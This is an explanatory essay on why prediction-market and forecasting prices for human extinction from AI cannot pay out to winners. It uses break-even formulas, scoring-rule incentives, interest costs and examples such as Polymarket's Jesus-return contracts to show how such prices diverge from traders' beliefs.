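# Why markets on human extinction from AI cannot pay out, and how to read their prices

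## What a contract on human extinction pays, and to whom

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on future events, such as who will win an election or a basketball title. Most people read a contract's price as a probability, so if a contract pays a dollar when the event happens and costs 20 cents, they take the event to have a 20% chance. A few of these contracts are on whether artificial intelligence will kill everyone on Earth, and people quote their prices in arguments about AI risk alongside researchers' personal guesses.

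Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)* (the P is for probability), cites two of the high guesses. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, considers 10% "not unreasonable" but adds that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Harford explains that the standard way to test a forecast is to tie it to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. Waiting fails if humans go extinct, because nobody would be left to check the forecast.

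A contract that pays if AI kills everyone can't pay anyone, because no winner would be alive to collect. This undermines the usual reason for trusting a market, which is that traders who guess badly lose money. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of extinction from AI, was writing about the problem in 2007, and traders bring it up in the comments under the contracts.

### An ordinary contract

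A prediction market contract usually pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, and *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) starts from this form. In a contract on whether a certain candidate will win next year's election, a YES share pays $1 if the candidate wins, and a NO share pays $1 if the candidate loses. If a YES share costs $0.20, a NO share costs $0.80.

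The two prices have to add up to $1, because exactly one of the two shares will pay $1. If the pair cost $0.95, anyone could buy both and make five cents whoever won the election, and people would keep doing so until the gap closed. If the pair cost $1.05, traders could profit by selling both shares instead. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2005) describes how this could work at the Iowa Electronic Markets, a university-run exchange where a trader gets one share of each kind for every dollar of budget. A trader there could get the pair for $1 and sell the two shares separately for a total of $1.05.

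Each buyer pays the price of their own share up front. The YES buyer pays 20 cents and the NO buyer pays 80, which together make up the dollar that the winner will receive. Neither can default, because neither owes anything more. The exchange holds the money until settlement, when it declares the contract YES or NO and pays the winner. The YES buyer receives the dollar if the candidate wins, for a profit of 80 cents, and the NO buyer receives it otherwise, for a profit of 20 cents.

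In 2003 and 2004, the exchange Tradesports offered a contract that paid $1 if George W. Bush won re-election. On the eve of the vote, it cost $0.55.

### Why people read the price as a probability

The argument rests on the profit a trader expects when they disagree with the price. Here *p* is the YES price and *q* is the trader's own estimate of the probability. A YES share costs *p* and pays a dollar with probability *q*, so the expected gain from buying one is *q* − *p*. A NO share costs 1 − *p* and pays a dollar with probability 1 − *q*, so its expected gain is (1 − *q*) − (1 − *p*) = *p* − *q*. Unless *q* equals *p*, the trader expects to profit from buying one of the two.

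At a price of 0.20, a trader who believes the candidate has a 30% chance buys YES and expects to make ten cents a share, which pushes the price up. A trader who believes the chance is 10% buys NO for 80 cents, expects 90 cents back on average, and pushes the price down. The price settles where the two pressures balance. People read 0.20 as a 20% chance because, if it were badly wrong, anyone who knew something the others didn't could make money by trading, and that would move the price closer to the true chance.

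Researchers dispute how closely the price matches traders' average belief. Manski showed that if traders care only about their expected winnings, a price of 0.20 is compatible with an average belief anywhere between 4% and 36%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz responded with a model of more cautious traders in which the price equals the average belief exactly. They also found that under other plausible assumptions the price and the average belief usually stay close, with the widest gaps near 0 and 1.

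Prediction markets have a good record on ordinary questions. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) cites a comparison of the Iowa market with 964 polls over the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, in which the market was closer to the eventual result 74% of the time. But every contract in a record like that settled while its winners were alive to collect the money.

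The first assumption behind the normal reading of a market price is that winners collect. For elections, this is so obvious that hardly anyone states it.

It also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a trader whether or not the event happens. Wolfers and Zitzewitz build this into their model by assuming that the event affects traders' wealth only through the market, so nobody has a reason to buy shares as insurance. Without that condition, a homeowner who thinks there is a 1% chance of a fire may pay two cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the house burns down, because they will need the money most then. A price of 0.02 would overstate the chance of a fire, even though nobody has made a mistake.

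The last condition is that traders lose little by waiting for the payout. This is roughly true for an election a few weeks away, but not for a contract that runs for decades, because the money staked could have earned a return elsewhere.

### Real money, play money and points

Three kinds of site publish numbers on extinction or on questions like it, and newspapers tend to quote them all as "the odds".

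Real-money exchanges take stakes and make payouts in dollars. Maresca names Kalshi and Polymarket as the two largest. The US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, uses the official term "fully collateralized event contracts" (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). "Fully collateralized" means that the stakes already cover the entire payout, as the 20 and 80 cents did above.

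Play-money markets work the same way, except that traders can't cash out. On Manifold, the most relevant one here, users buy and sell YES and NO shares with a currency called mana. Successful traders gain a reputation and more mana to bet with. Manifold reports that its forecasts fall on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability, which is respectable for a market that pays no cash. It also hosts many contracts on the end of humanity. One of them, "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100", stood at 14% in June 2026 and had attracted 814 traders. Dillard's page *Manifold Creator* lists it among his markets.

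Users of the third kind of site don't buy anything. On Metaculus, the best known, each user enters a probability. The site combines these into one figure and awards points for accuracy once the outcome is clear. The Metaculus question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, which the user jzima opened in 2017, covers every possible cause. In November 2025 the combined forecast was 1%, from about 1,700 forecasters. A narrower question by lbiii (2024), *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, had a combined forecast of 2% in October 2025, from only 76 forecasters.

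The 2% seems inconsistent with Manifold's 14%. If AI kills everybody, the population has fallen below 5,000, so the question about 5,000 people should have the higher figure, but its figure is one seventh of Manifold's. The two numbers are about eight months apart and come from different crowds, which may explain part of the gap. They also differ in kind, because only the 14% is an extinction price, meaning the price of a YES share in a contract on human extinction, whereas the 2% is a summary of forecasts that people entered.

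### The same contract on extinction

The next contract pays 1 if AI has driven humanity extinct by a given year. Everything else, including the price of 0.20, is the same as in the election example. We'll call the YES buyer the pessimist and the NO buyer the optimist. The rules for deciding the outcome can be quite strict. Manifold's contract on extinction from any cause before 2030 resolves NO if even one human is alive anywhere in the observable universe on 1 January 2030.

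| Who holds what | In which world | What the rules award | What the holder can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist: one YES share, bought for 0.20 | Humanity survives | 0 | Nothing. The 0.20 is gone |
| Pessimist: one YES share, bought for 0.20 | AI kills everyone | 1 | Nothing. The holder is dead, and so is everyone who might pay |
| Optimist: one NO share, bought for 0.80 | Humanity survives | 1 | Spend it, once the deadline has passed |
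| Optimist: one NO share, bought for 0.80 | AI kills everyone | 0 | Nothing, but the 0.80 would have been no use either |

As the last column shows, the pessimist ends up with nothing whether or not AI causes extinction. The optimist gains if humanity survives and otherwise loses only money that no one could have spent. In the election contract, each side risked money for a chance to win money it could spend, but here the pessimist takes on all of the risk and can't win.

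Traders who bet on extinction can't collect if they're right. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists a playful Manifold contract on whether an AI that wiped out humanity would go on to settle the relevant markets correctly. Even if it did, or if the site's servers outlasted its owners and credited the right accounts, the payout would be worthless, because dollars and mana have value only if people survive. So the second assumption fails too. The model of Wolfers and Zitzewitz assumes that the event doesn't affect traders' wealth outside the market, and extinction would make all of that wealth worthless.

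Homeowners will pay more for fire insurance than they expect to lose to fire, because money is worth more to them after a fire. Money would be worth nothing to traders after extinction, so the contract's price should be lower than the probability they assign to extinction.

NO holders have a smaller problem, which is that they must wait until the deadline to be paid, because extinction could happen on any day before then. A contract on the year 2100 ties up their stake for more than seventy years. In *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, Scrooge McDuck, a pseudonymous user who creates markets on Manifold, observes that YES holders can't win mana without being dead, while NO holders can find better annual returns elsewhere. The user concludes that these prices aren't very informative and "trade more like opinion polls".

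One way for a pessimist to profit is to sell early. If something frightening happens and the price climbs from 0.20 to 0.30, a YES holder can sell and keep the difference while money still has a use. The buyer then owns the same uncollectable claim and can profit only by finding another buyer. Such trading makes the price depend on what people expect other traders to pay later, which may or may not have much to do with the risk of extinction.

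The other way is a loophole. A commenter on Manifold's 2030 contract points out that its rules count only biological humans. If everyone had uploaded their minds to computers by the deadline, the contract would resolve YES, and the uploaded winners could collect if Manifold still existed. This is a fair reading of the rules, but it has little to do with what most people want to learn from the price, which is whether AI will kill them.

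The defect also makes the track record uninformative. Anyone who doubts an ordinary market can look up all the events it priced at 20% and count how many happened. With extinction contracts, loopholes aside, every settlement that anyone sees will be a NO. Humanity's survival to 2100 would be consistent with a true risk of either 1% or 14%, and no collection of past extinction contracts can distinguish the two. Sites that award points instead of money have the same problem. Forecasters receive points only if someone survives, so whenever there are scores to compare, the forecaster who answered 0% has the best one.

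According to the table, traders have no reason to hold a YES share to the end at any price, however likely they think extinction is. Yet Dillard's contract stood at 14%. Either some traders are buying for reasons the table leaves out, or too few people think it is worthwhile to bet against them. By the end of this report, a reader should be able to judge how far such a price could be from what traders believe, in which direction, and whether another bet or question would be a better guide to the risk.

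## Working out what each side should pay when winnings vanish

Suppose two people bet on whether a shop will go bankrupt, and they stake the shop's own gift cards. The person who bets on bankruptcy can only win worthless cards. The person who bets on survival can win cards that still work, but has to leave their own cards in the pot until the bet is over. If they think the shop is in trouble, they may prefer to spend their cards today. A contract on human extinction has the same problem, because extinction would make all money worthless.

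The break-even price is the price at which a trader expects neither gain nor loss, counting only money they can use. To keep the first version simple, assume that money earns no interest, that everyone holds their shares until a single settlement date, and that extinction comes before that date if it comes at all. From here on, *p* is the trader's own probability of extinction and *q* is the YES price. (This swaps the letters from the election example.)

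### The YES side

A YES share on extinction never pays its buyer anything usable, so its break-even price is 0, whether the buyer thinks the chance of extinction is 1% or 99%.

This hurts the NO side too, because NO buyers can profit only from what YES buyers put in. If every trader cared only about money they could spend, nobody would buy YES, and there would be no contract to trade.

### The NO side depends on what else the money would do

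A NO share costs 1 − *q* and pays a dollar if humanity survives. Whether that is a good deal depends on what the trader would otherwise have done with the money.

Some traders would otherwise have left the money in a drawer until the settlement date. If humanity survives, a NO share gives them a dollar instead of the 1 − *q* they would have kept, a gain of *q*. If humanity dies out, both the share and the cash are worthless. Their expected gain from buying is therefore (1 − *p*)*q*, which is positive at any YES price above 0 unless they are certain of extinction. Their estimate of the risk affects how much they expect to gain, but never gives them a reason not to buy.

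Other traders would have spent the money this week or given it away, getting its full value of 1 − *q* whatever happened afterwards. If they buy NO, they trade that value for a dollar that arrives with probability 1 − *p*, so their expected gain is (1 − *p*) − (1 − *q*) = *q* − *p*. They expect to gain only if the price *q* is higher than their own probability *p*, as in an election market.

The table takes a dollar version of Dillard's Manifold contract, at its price of 14%, and a trader who puts the risk at 20%.

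| Expected gain per share | Stake would otherwise be saved | Stake would otherwise be spent now |
|---|---|---|
| YES, bought for $0.14 | −$0.11 | −$0.14 |
| NO, bought for $0.86 | +$0.11 | −$0.06 |

The saver thinks extinction is more likely than the market price implies, yet expects to make 11 cents by betting against it. The spender would lose on either share and should stay out. In an election market, someone who believed 20% when the price was 14% would buy YES and push the price up. In the extinction market, a saver with that belief buys NO and pushes the price down, while a spender doesn't trade.

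### When to bet against doom whatever you believe

Given this asymmetry, buying NO makes sense with money that would otherwise sit unused until settlement, as long as the trader isn't certain of extinction, the exchange pays the survivors, and the money couldn't earn a return elsewhere. A NO holder who is wrong won't be alive to regret it. People often conclude from this that everyone should buy NO, but the reasoning fails for money that has a good use before settlement.

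Someone whose *p* is below the price should buy NO anyway, so the advice changes the decision only for people who think the risk is higher than the price. They are the least likely to have idle savings. *Bets on an Extreme Future* points out that a 20-year-old who expects the economy to end suddenly in 2040 won't save for retirement.

They may also have something urgent to spend the money on. In the discussion under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, a commenter tells Colbourn, who took the pessimist's side, that he would do better to donate to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development. The alternative was to lock up twice as much money, which the commenter said he would never get back. That bet was structured differently from a market contract, but the same reasoning applies to a NO share. Someone who thinks a donation today might help prevent everyone's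 death has little reason to forgo it for a profit of 14 cents in 2100.

Mana is closer to the money in the drawer, because nobody can buy groceries with it. A Manifold user who doesn't bet it on one contract will mostly keep it or bet it on another. Leaving aside what those other bets might earn, a pessimist therefore has a better reason to buy NO on Manifold than on an exchange that takes dollars.

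Many of these contracts cover only extinction caused by AI, but a NO holder can't spend their winnings after extinction from any cause. The economist Bryan Caplan, who had bet against Yudkowsky on AI ending the world, wrote at Econlib (2017) that he would have been happy to offer the same odds on the world ending for any reason, because he couldn't collect in any of those cases. Suppose a trader gives AI a 10% chance of killing everyone before the deadline and everything else a 2% chance. If an asteroid kills everyone, NO wins, but the trader can't spend the dollar. The trader therefore has an 88% chance of getting a usable dollar. If they would otherwise have spent the stake, their break-even YES price is 12%, although they think the event named in the contract has only a 10% chance. In the calculations for NO, *p* has to include extinction from every cause.

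### When money keeps some of its value

Money would still have some value after most catastrophes. Let *v* be the value of a dollar to the trader after the event, as a fraction of its value if the event didn't happen. For extinction *v* is 0, and for an ordinary election it is about 1.

Take a trader who would otherwise save the stake. If they buy YES, they lose *q* with probability 1 − *p*. With probability *p* they gain 1 − *q*, but each dollar of it is worth only *v*. They break even when the two sides balance:

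*pv*(1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*)*q*

Solving for the price gives

*q* = *pv* / (*pv* + 1 − *p*)

The NO buyer faces the same sums with the signs reversed and has the same break-even price. So as long as *v* is above 0, traders who disagree can still do business with each other, but they will do it at a price below what they believe. For someone who thinks the event has a 20% chance, the formula gives these prices:

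| *v* | Break-even price at *p* = 20% | A catastrophe that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Human extinction |
| 0.1 | 2.4% | A nuclear war or pandemic that kills most people and closes most banks |
| 0.5 | 11.1% | A disaster that spares the trader and the exchange but halves what a dollar buys |
| 1 | 20% | A costly accident somewhere else, with money and daily life much as before |

The right-hand column is guesswork, because *v* combines the trader's chance of being alive, the exchange's chance of paying out, and what a dollar would then buy. Any one of these can bring *v* close to 0. If AI reduced the population below 5,000, as in the Metaculus question, a random person's chance of surviving would be less than one in a million, so *v* for a contract on that outcome would be practically 0.

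The value also varies between traders. Someone in Australia might expect their local bank to survive a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere, but they would still hold a claim to US dollars on an exchange that may no longer exist.

A trader's winnings can still be worth something after the trader dies. People buy life insurance because their families will be able to spend the payout. Extinction is different because it kills the heirs as well.

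The formula is easier to remember as odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

*q* / (1 − *q*) = *v* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

A belief of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. If *v* is 0.1, the break-even price has odds of 1 to 40, or 2.4%. Dividing a price's odds by *v* recovers the belief. A price of 10% on a catastrophe implies that traders believe 53% if *v* is 0.1, but only 36% if *v* is 0.2. Hardly anyone could say which of those values is right for a nuclear war, so even this correction is crude. It is impossible for extinction, because the break-even price is 0 for every belief short of certainty.

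The formula also covers the homeowner insuring against a fire. Their *v* is about 2, so the price they pay is about double the probability.

The formula also handles a trader who would have spent part of the stake and saved the rest. For a NO share on extinction, the fraction they would have spent replaces *v*. Someone who thinks extinction has a 20% chance and would have spent half of the money breaks even at a YES price of 11.1%. At a YES price of 14%, they should buy NO, but someone with the same belief who would have spent all of the money should not.

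### The same problem with scores

Metaculus has no shares and scores forecasts instead. According to its *Scores FAQ*, all of these scores are based on the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A forecaster who gave the outcome 80% scores −0.22, one who gave it 1% scores −4.6, and a perfect forecast scores 0. The rule is "proper", which means that forecasters get the best average score by entering exactly what they believe.

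That assumes they care equally about the score in both outcomes. The next table shows a forecaster who puts the chance of extinction at 20%. The last column counts the score only if someone is alive to receive it.

| Forecast | Score if humanity survives | Score if it doesn't | Average score | Average, counting survival only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.223 | −1.609 | −0.500 | −0.179 |
| 1% | −0.010 | −4.605 | −0.929 | −0.008 |
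| 0.1% | −0.001 | −6.908 | −1.382 | −0.001 |

The honest forecast of 20% is the best of the three by the ordinary average but the worst in the last column. The best there is 0.1%, the lowest forecast Metaculus accepts.

The forecaster chooses a forecast *g* to maximise *pv* ln(*g*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *g*), where *v* is now how much the forecaster cares about a score received after the event. The maximum is at *g* = *pv* / (*pv* + 1 − *p*), the same formula as for the price. When *v* is 0, only the second term remains, and it is highest at *g* = 0 whatever the forecaster believes.

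In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) describes a manager who asks for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy when the quarter is over. A bankrupt firm won't pay anybody, so the respondent should say zero. Lehmann also explains that a small chance of a forecast being checked isn't a problem in itself. If Metaculus scored one question in ten, chosen at random, forecasters would still do best by answering honestly, because the chance of being scored would be the same whichever way the question turned out, whereas a forecast about extinction can be scored only if extinction doesn't happen.

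The rule is general. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, use a result by the statistician Dennis Lindley to show that a proper score stops being proper once one outcome counts for more than another. They looked for the effect in Metaculus questions that can resolve YES early but can resolve NO only at the deadline. An impatient forecaster cares more about the early score, so we would expect their forecasts to be too high.

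Hoga and Lehmann compared the forecasts of 202 users on these questions with the same users' forecasts on events with a fixed date, such as elections. When users said 25%, the fixed-date events happened 23.2% of the time and the others only 17.1% of the time. The gap remained after they adjusted for topic. They concede that a mistaken belief about this kind of event could produce the same pattern. But in a small set of questions with reversed wording, the error was reversed too, which suggests that incentives affect the forecasts.

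Extinction can also come early, but nobody would be there to enjoy the early score, so the incentive pushes the forecast down instead of up. The study is still relevant because it suggests that forecasters on this site respond to such incentives, though far less than pure score-maximisers would.

Metaculus' *FAQ* says that a yes-or-no question needs a clear way to resolve in each direction, because forecasters will otherwise favour the only answer that can ever count. After some unclear reports in February, a question on whether Russian troops would enter Kyiv before the end of 2022 could only have resolved as Yes or Ambiguous, so the administrators closed it as Ambiguous. The question by jzima on extinction is still open, but the rule ought to apply to it too, because only administrators can resolve questions and none of them would be alive to resolve this one as Yes.

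### Why forecasters might be honest anyway

Metaculus encourages forecasters to enter their true beliefs on questions where extinction distorts the incentives. This is only a request, but people may well comply. In *Preferences for Truth-telling*, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined data from 90 experiments in which people could gain by misreporting something only they knew, and found that people "lie surprisingly little". The main reasons seem to be that people want to be honest and to be seen as honest.

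Lying on a question about 2100 also gains very little. A comment on the forum post *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* quoted a half-joking Metaculus user who recommended the lowest possible probability, because it would win the most points if humanity survived and nobody would care otherwise. Another commenter replied that by 2100 the user would almost certainly be dead, Metaculus would be gone, or the points would no longer interest the user. Someone then estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus still exists, a 1% chance that the user is alive, and a 15% chance that they still care, which makes the chance of all three roughly one in ten thousand. Even a slight preference for accuracy would outweigh that small an expected gain.

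The numbers on the site fit this fairly well. The 1% for extinction before 2100 is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, and it would have been 0.1% if most users had been playing for points. Users could still be lowering their answers, say from 3% to 1%, and we couldn't tell from the median.

Both of these defences have limits. The one based on distance fails for short deadlines, because a user who forecasts extinction before 2030 can expect to see the score if humanity survives, and to care about it. A reward too remote to tempt anyone into lying also gives no one a reason to think carefully. Lehmann notes that finding out what one really thinks takes effort, which a respondent has no financial reason to make if the pay doesn't depend on the answer. A sincere forecast for 2100 may therefore reflect only thirty seconds' thought.

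### Could a YES buyer get anything out of it?

*Bets on an Extreme Future* suggests that if AI transforms the world gradually, people who bet on AI events could have a few years to enjoy their winnings. This works for bets on events that come before extinction, but a contract on extinction itself can't pay YES while anyone is alive. Even if extinction is slow, YES holders can get money for their shares only by selling them to someone else.

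However, an exchange might settle the contract before the last deaths, once the outcome looked certain, which would make *v* greater than 0. Suppose there is a 30% chance that extinction is slow enough to see coming, a 20% chance that the exchange pays early if it is, and that a dollar still buys half of what it used to. Multiplying these gives a *v* of 0.03, so a trader who puts the chance of extinction at 20% would pay 0.7 cents for a YES share. These numbers are invented, but they would have to be much higher to bring the price close to 14 cents.

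Even 0.7 cents may be too much. The exchange can pay early only if it is obvious that everyone is going to die, and by then shopkeepers have little reason to accept dollars. To spend the money, winners would need a period when the exchange was convinced but shopkeepers still had doubts. Money might be worth more than usual during that period if it could buy a place in a shelter, but if the shelter kept people alive, the contract should have resolved NO.

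Some traders may simply care about being right. They can't enjoy that after extinction, but they can enjoy making the prediction publicly beforehand. The economist Scott Sumner, commenting at Econlib on Caplan's bet, suggested that it might be about two prominent intellectuals putting their predictions on record, and not about the money at all. A pessimist can rationally buy YES for the same reason. But how much they will pay depends on how much they value making the statement, and two people who agree on the risk may value that very differently.

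Entering a forecast on Metaculus is free. A pessimist who enters 20% gives up a slightly better score that they will probably not live to see. On a market at 14%, they have to pay 14 cents for every YES share and won't get it back. So for distant deadlines, a forecaster who mildly prefers honesty has little reason to enter a number below their true belief, while a trader would need to care enough about honesty to pay for it.

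## Adding the cost of money locked up for years

In a dollar version of Dillard's contract, a trader who buys NO for 86 cents would get $1 in 2100, which is better than holding the 86 cents in cash. But in an account that pays 4% a year, the 86 cents would grow to about $15 by then. If humanity dies out, both the share and the account are worthless. So the trader should leave the contract alone, even if they are certain that AI is harmless.

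The opportunity cost of a stake is what the money would have earned in its best other use. This cost grows with the time to settlement, so the longer a contract runs, the higher the YES price has to be before anyone gains by betting NO.

### The price ceiling

A NO share costs 1 − *q* and pays $1 after *T* years. If the trader puts the same money into a safe asset at a yearly rate *r*, it grows to (1 − *q*)(1 + *r*)^*T*. The NO share earns more only if that sum is less than $1, which means that

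*q* > 1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*T*)

The right-hand side is the price ceiling, the YES price above which buying NO earns more than the trader's other uses of the money. Fear of extinction may itself affect interest rates, but here *r* is whatever return the trader can get elsewhere.

| Years to settlement | Price ceiling at 4% | Price ceiling at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 9.1% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 31.7% |
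| 10 | 32.4% | 61.4% |
| 25 | 62.5% | 90.8% |

US Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the government, paid about 4% in 2026. The 10% rate is for traders who would accept the risk of owning shares, and is roughly the long-run average return on shares in large American companies.

A 25-year contract can therefore stay at 60% even when that price is too high, because nobody would profit by correcting it. A NO share would cost 40 cents, which would grow to $1.07 in 25 years at 4%, so even a trader who knew the event was impossible would earn more from the safe asset than from the share's $1 payout. Someone who read the price as a probability would think the event more likely than not.

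The ceiling also falls as the deadline approaches. A contract that always trades at its ceiling starts at 62.5%, falls to 32.4% with ten years to go and ends at 0. This decline would look like steadily growing optimism, even though no trader had changed their mind.

For an ordinary event, traders who think it might happen need an even higher YES price before they buy NO. The safe asset pays whatever happens, but NO pays only with probability 1 − *p*, so they buy NO only if *q* is above 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 + *r*)^(−*T*). In an extinction, a saver loses the safe asset too, so *p* drops out of the comparison, as it did when the alternative was keeping the money in a drawer. This means a saver who puts the risk at 50% has the same ceiling as one who puts it at zero.

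### Why prices drift towards 50%

Lock-up also costs YES buyers money, but much less than it costs NO buyers when the event is unlikely. Antweiler (2012), in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, attributes the resulting bias to the different amounts of money the two sides put at risk.

Suppose an ordinary event has a 20% chance of happening, and the market on it settles in a year. If the YES price falls to 18 cents, a YES buyer expects to make 2 cents on a stake of 18, a return of 11%. If the price rises to 22 cents, a NO buyer also expects to make 2 cents, but on a stake of 78, a return of less than 3%. Traders who can earn 4% elsewhere will correct the first error but not the second. So prices of unlikely events can stay too high more easily than too low. For likely events, NO is cheaper than YES, so prices can stay too low more easily than too high.

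Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, reach the same result by considering who stays out of the market. Suppose traders want at least $1.10 back at settlement for every dollar they put in now. At a YES price of 20 cents, they will buy YES only if they think the chance is above 22%, and NO only if they think it is below 12%. Everyone in between stays out. That range extends eight points below the price but only two above it, so most of the missing traders are people who would have pushed the price down. Under fairly mild assumptions about how beliefs are distributed around the price, their absence raises it.

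Page and Clemen then looked for the bias in 512,612 trades from 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade, nearly all of which had run for more than a month. Events priced at 20% happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80% happened 87.4% of the time. The gap was wider in political markets, where events priced at 20% happened 10.9% of the time. It was also wider for trades made more than 100 days before settlement, as the theory predicts.

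A trader could have exploited the error with a simple rule of buying above 50 cents and selling below it, which would have earned an average of 9.55% in the later half of the markets. That profit disappears for a trader who discounts future money at 25% a year, so only fairly patient traders had a reason to correct the mispricing.

Some of the bias probably has other causes. People know less about distant events, which could make prices less accurate even if interest rates had no effect. Burgi, Deng and Whelan find that modest disagreement among traders and a slight tendency to overstate small probabilities are enough to produce the pattern on Kalshi.

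The theory also fails for prices near 0 or 100 cents. When savings accounts pay 5%, nobody who trades purely for profit should buy YES above about 95 cents, or NO when YES is below about 5 cents, in a contract with a year or more to run. People on Intrade did both. Page and Clemen suggest that these traders enjoyed gambling or wanted to send a message by moving the price. If so, the trades that set very low and very high prices on distant events are the least informative about the odds.

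### A contract on the return of Jesus Christ

The effect of lock-up is hard to separate from traders' beliefs when nobody knows the true probability. An event that nearly everyone considers impossible avoids this problem. Polymarket opened a contract on such an event in March 2025, asking whether Jesus Christ would return that year.

The price reached 5% and then settled at about 3%. According to *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, pushing it down to 1% would have meant locking up more than $1 million until the end of the year for a return of about 1%. With nine months to go and 4% a year available elsewhere, the price ceiling was 2.9%. So we would expect a price of about 3% if every NO buyer was sure of winning.

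Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) put the total staked at $3.3 million. Parry (2026) explains in *Why is "Will Jesus Christ return" a Polymarket bet?* that the 5.5% annual gain went to people who bought NO at the spring peak, when the price of YES was above the ceiling.

Polymarket opened another contract for 2026, and by December traders had traded over $70 million on it. YES was priced between 1% and 4% for most of the year. On 12 June, with 202 days left, CryptoSlate's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?* gave the price as 2.1% and treated it as a judgement about the deadline. The price ceiling for 202 days at 4% annual interest is also 2.1%, so the price could have been the same even if everyone thought the event impossible. The exact match is partly luck, since the price was well below the ceiling at other times.

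The ceiling explains why nobody sells YES down to zero, but not why anybody buys it. The LessWrong post considers sincere belief, jokes and the hope that Polymarket will settle the contract wrongly, but treats the demand for cash as the more likely reason. If a more exciting market opens later in the year, NO holders may want their money back before December, and they have to sell at a loss to get it. The discussion under *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* gives an example. Someone who paid 97 cents for NO wants to buy a share in the New York mayoral election that costs 70 cents and that they think is worth 85. They sell their NO share for 95 cents to raise the money, which lets a YES holder who paid 3 cents sell for 5.

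The post's best evidence comes from the 2024 US election. A week before the vote, the price of Kamala Harris winning Kentucky, where she had almost no chance, was about 0.3%. On election day it rose to about 1.5% because NO holders were selling to raise cash for other bets. Anyone who bought YES at the lower price and sold at the higher one made five times their money, regardless of Harris's chances. A commenter mentions another motive for buying YES: Polymarket rewards people who keep offers open, and at very low prices they have to offer to buy as well as sell.

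In February 2026, traders got another reason to buy YES when Polymarket added a second contract, on whether the price of the first would be above 5% at a certain hour. *When Derivatives Distort The Odds On Polymarket, Fake News Follows* (Edelstein, 2026) recounts that the price of the first contract then rose from about 2.5 to 4.7 cents as people tried to influence the result of the second. Polymarket announced on X that the odds had gone up. The peak price was above the ceiling, which was then about 3.4 cents, so someone who bought NO at the peak and held it until the market resolved would have earned more than a Treasury bill paid.

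A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that if Jesus did return, people would probably stop using money, so YES holders in that market, as in an extinction market, can profit only by selling early. The price still stayed above 1% for most of two years. We might therefore see a one-year extinction price of 2% or 3% even if nobody in the market thought there was any risk.

### Paying interest on positions

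To offset the cost of the wait, Antweiler proposes that the exchange invest traders' money in a mixed portfolio and pass on the returns. Intrade paid interest at bank rates on balances over $20,000, but Page and Clemen still found the bias in its prices. They suggest that too few traders qualified for interest, or that the rate was too low for good traders. For example, a trader who makes 2% on each bet and can make five bets in a row each year gives up more than 10% a year by staking the money on one long contract.

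The two largest exchanges now pay interest on open positions. Kalshi began in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. According to Maresca, Kalshi was paying 3.25% a year and Polymarket 4% in February 2026. Both exchanges calculate interest on the current market value of the shares, so a trader whose shares have halved in price gets half as much. Parry's comparison of the 2026 Jesus contract with a Treasury bill leaves out this interest. If Polymarket's 4% had applied to that contract, the ceiling would have been close to zero, and other motives would have to explain the whole price.

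No interest-paying contract with a term of two years or more has yet reached its end, so Maresca simulated the effect. Each simulated market had ten traders, all played by OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2. Their instructions gave half of them a high tolerance for risk and the other half a medium one. Each trader started with $10,000 and a private clue about the probability of an unnamed event, which consisted of 200 random draws. The true probability was either 5% or 95%, but the traders didn't know that. They traded for ten rounds and then divided their remaining cash between a safe asset at 4% a year and a risky one with an expected return of 10%.

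Maresca varied whether the event settled after four days or two years, and whether positions earned the safe rate or nothing. Each of the four combinations ran 100 times. Traders got equally good information in all of them, so the comparison avoids the usual problem that people know less about distant events.

| Time to settlement | Interest on positions | Average error of the final price, in percentage points | Share of wealth held in contracts |
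|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | No | 2.0 | 74.9% |
| 2 years | No | 2.8 | 16.9% |
| 4 days | Yes | 2.0 | 74.4% |
| 2 years | Yes | 2.1 | 61.6% |

Without interest, the longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the error, and paying interest removed about 83% of that increase. Interest had a much larger effect on participation. Traders in the two-year market kept 16.9% of their wealth in contracts when no interest was paid and 61.6% when it was.

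The 0.72 points are surprisingly few. Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model predicted about 6, with an event that has a 5% chance trading at around 11%. The ceiling formula for ordinary events allows a price of up to 12% in that case before a NO buyer gains. But a price only reaches its ceiling if something pushes it up, and these traders had little reason to overpay for YES. They had no reason to bet as a joke or to send a message, and no second market to manipulate.

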